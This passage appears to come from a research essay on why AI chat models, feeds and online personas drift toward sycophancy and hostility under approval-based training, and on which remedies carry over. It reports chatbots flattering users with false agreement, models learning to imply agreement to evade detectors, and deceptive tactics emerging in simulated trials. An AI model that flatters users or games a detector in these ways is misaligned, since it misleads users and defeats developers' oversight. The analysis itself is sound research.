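This doesn't prove that participants rejected accuracy, because there is no correct answer about the four-day week and they did not see the accuracy test. They may have disliked the disagreement itself, or how the chatbot expressed it. The sycophantic versions earned no better ratings than the unmodified one, so flattery beyond a chatbot's usual level may bring no extra approval. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain.

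Engagement data also reflects some things people really want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so both groups may have known what they were choosing.

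Users can be wrong in two ways. A person who scrolls for too long may know it and regret it, which is the case Kleinberg and colleagues model. Asking people to think again helps with this kind of error, but not when they approve of a flattering answer because they don't know it is false. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted both the integrity and the competence of the sycophantic chatbot more. Williams and colleagues list both short-sightedness and ignorance of what the chatbot has done among the reasons user feedback goes wrong.

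### Intent, audiences and written principles

Operators often intend the result. Emily Hart's operator wanted captions that drew a reaction, and Chai openly trains for longer sessions. But an operator can want a high score without wanting every trait that raises it. One way to check whether an operator wants a trait is to ask if they would keep it if it brought no benefit. Emily's operator held none of her views, so he would have had little reason to keep writing her captions.

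A harder test is whether the operator would accept a lower score to remove the trait. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though users' ratings had looked good. Emily's operator continued until Instagram removed the account. The two operators therefore differ in motive and in blame, but selection works the same way whether or not the operator likes the result.

Audiences also differ from paid raters, who follow instructions and judge whatever the developer gives them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found signs that this difference affects how strongly people prefer agreement. The crowdworkers who compared answers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data chose as if they had written the requests, while visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on models they were trying out themselves. When the user's claim had higher stakes, the crowdworkers' preference for agreement shrank from a margin of 12.5 points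 to 2.9, while the visitors' grew from 7.8 to 16.3.

The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who is rating. A cleaner experiment would have people rate answers to their own prompts and to strangers' prompts. It would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts make models more sycophantic.

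An audience can also change by losing members. Suppose half of a persona's 100 followers approve of attacks on outsiders, and ten of the others leave after each attack. After three attacks, approval rises from 50% to 71%, although nobody has changed their mind. A paid rater who disapproves keeps voting against the attacks. These differences suggest that paid raters cause less drift than audiences do, and that chat models will resemble personas more closely as developers train on their own users' reactions.

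The most serious objection is that developers also train chat models on written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and on tasks with checkable answers. If a code test or proof checker rewards a wrong answer, the specification is faulty, and the developer can correct it without changing anyone's tastes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes sycophancy as a general property of models trained with RLHF. That claim is too strong if it means such models must be noticeably sycophantic, since some models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests hardly ever agreed inappropriately.

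Still, a principle can counteract the drift only if it affects the score. El and Zou prompted the models to be faithful to the facts, but the audience's choices didn't depend on faithfulness, and most of the trained models drifted anyway. In the simulated Old Bailey trials, instructions against deceptive tactics became less effective during training, and a penalty in the reward worked better. The objection is therefore right that developers can prevent much of the drift, but optimizing for approval still creates pressure toward it.

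### Which remedies carry over

In principle, anyone who controls the score can reduce an unwanted trait by penalizing it. For example, Shapira and colleagues penalize agreement with false beliefs, and Milli and colleagues rank less hostile tweets first when readers' preferences are tied.

Both need a reliable detector. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit or hidden in selective framing, and that training against a detector can exploit its mistakes. A chat model could learn to imply that the user is right instead of saying so. People who write posts can reword them to get past a ranking algorithm's detector, though the algorithm itself can't.

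Surveys are more useful for feeds than for chat models. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. In their model, satisfaction eventually rises with the length of a visit if *q* is greater than *p*, and eventually falls if *p* is greater. A platform could use the results to learn whether its content is more like salad or potato chips. This method relies on users being able to judge their own visits, which is doubtful when a chatbot has flattered them. Surveys of readers also do little to help the people those readers enjoy seeing attacked.

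Training on return visits may reduce drift in a recommender but cause it in a companion chatbot. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender that learns from when users come back, on the theory that returning reflects a more considered preference than clicking. That makes sense for a feed people regret using. But in the simulations of Slingshot's mental health chatbot, selecting for users' agreement achieved nearly all of the predicted gain in retention, so a companion trained on return visits could easily become more sycophantic.

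Break reminders help against temptation but not against error. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with little value and little appeal to the user's impulsive side. Adding these reminders should shorten visits a lot on a tempting platform and hardly at all elsewhere. A companion app could use them in long conversations, but they would do nothing about an individual wrong answer.

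Accuracy checks also work wherever there is something to check against, such as the product page behind an advertisement or the article behind a post. They would have caught Emily Hart's claim to be a nurse, but not her opinions on immigration.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues show that written values can guide feeds as well as chat models. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could distinguish their usual feed from a version ranked by values they had chosen, though less reliably when they had adjusted several values at once. The experiments did not establish whether people would be better off with such a feed or keep using it. The researchers acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same method to impose its own values on users.

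A chat company can change the reward it trains its model on, and a social media company can change its ranking. Either change may reduce engagement, but it can also improve the company's reputation or avoid legal trouble. The operator of a persona like Emily Hart has much less to lose, since an invented nurse has no reputation outside the account and a banned account is easy to replace. So the remedy for such personas has to come mainly from the platform, which can stop promoting posts for drawing angry replies, or rank a post lower when the people it attacks object to it.
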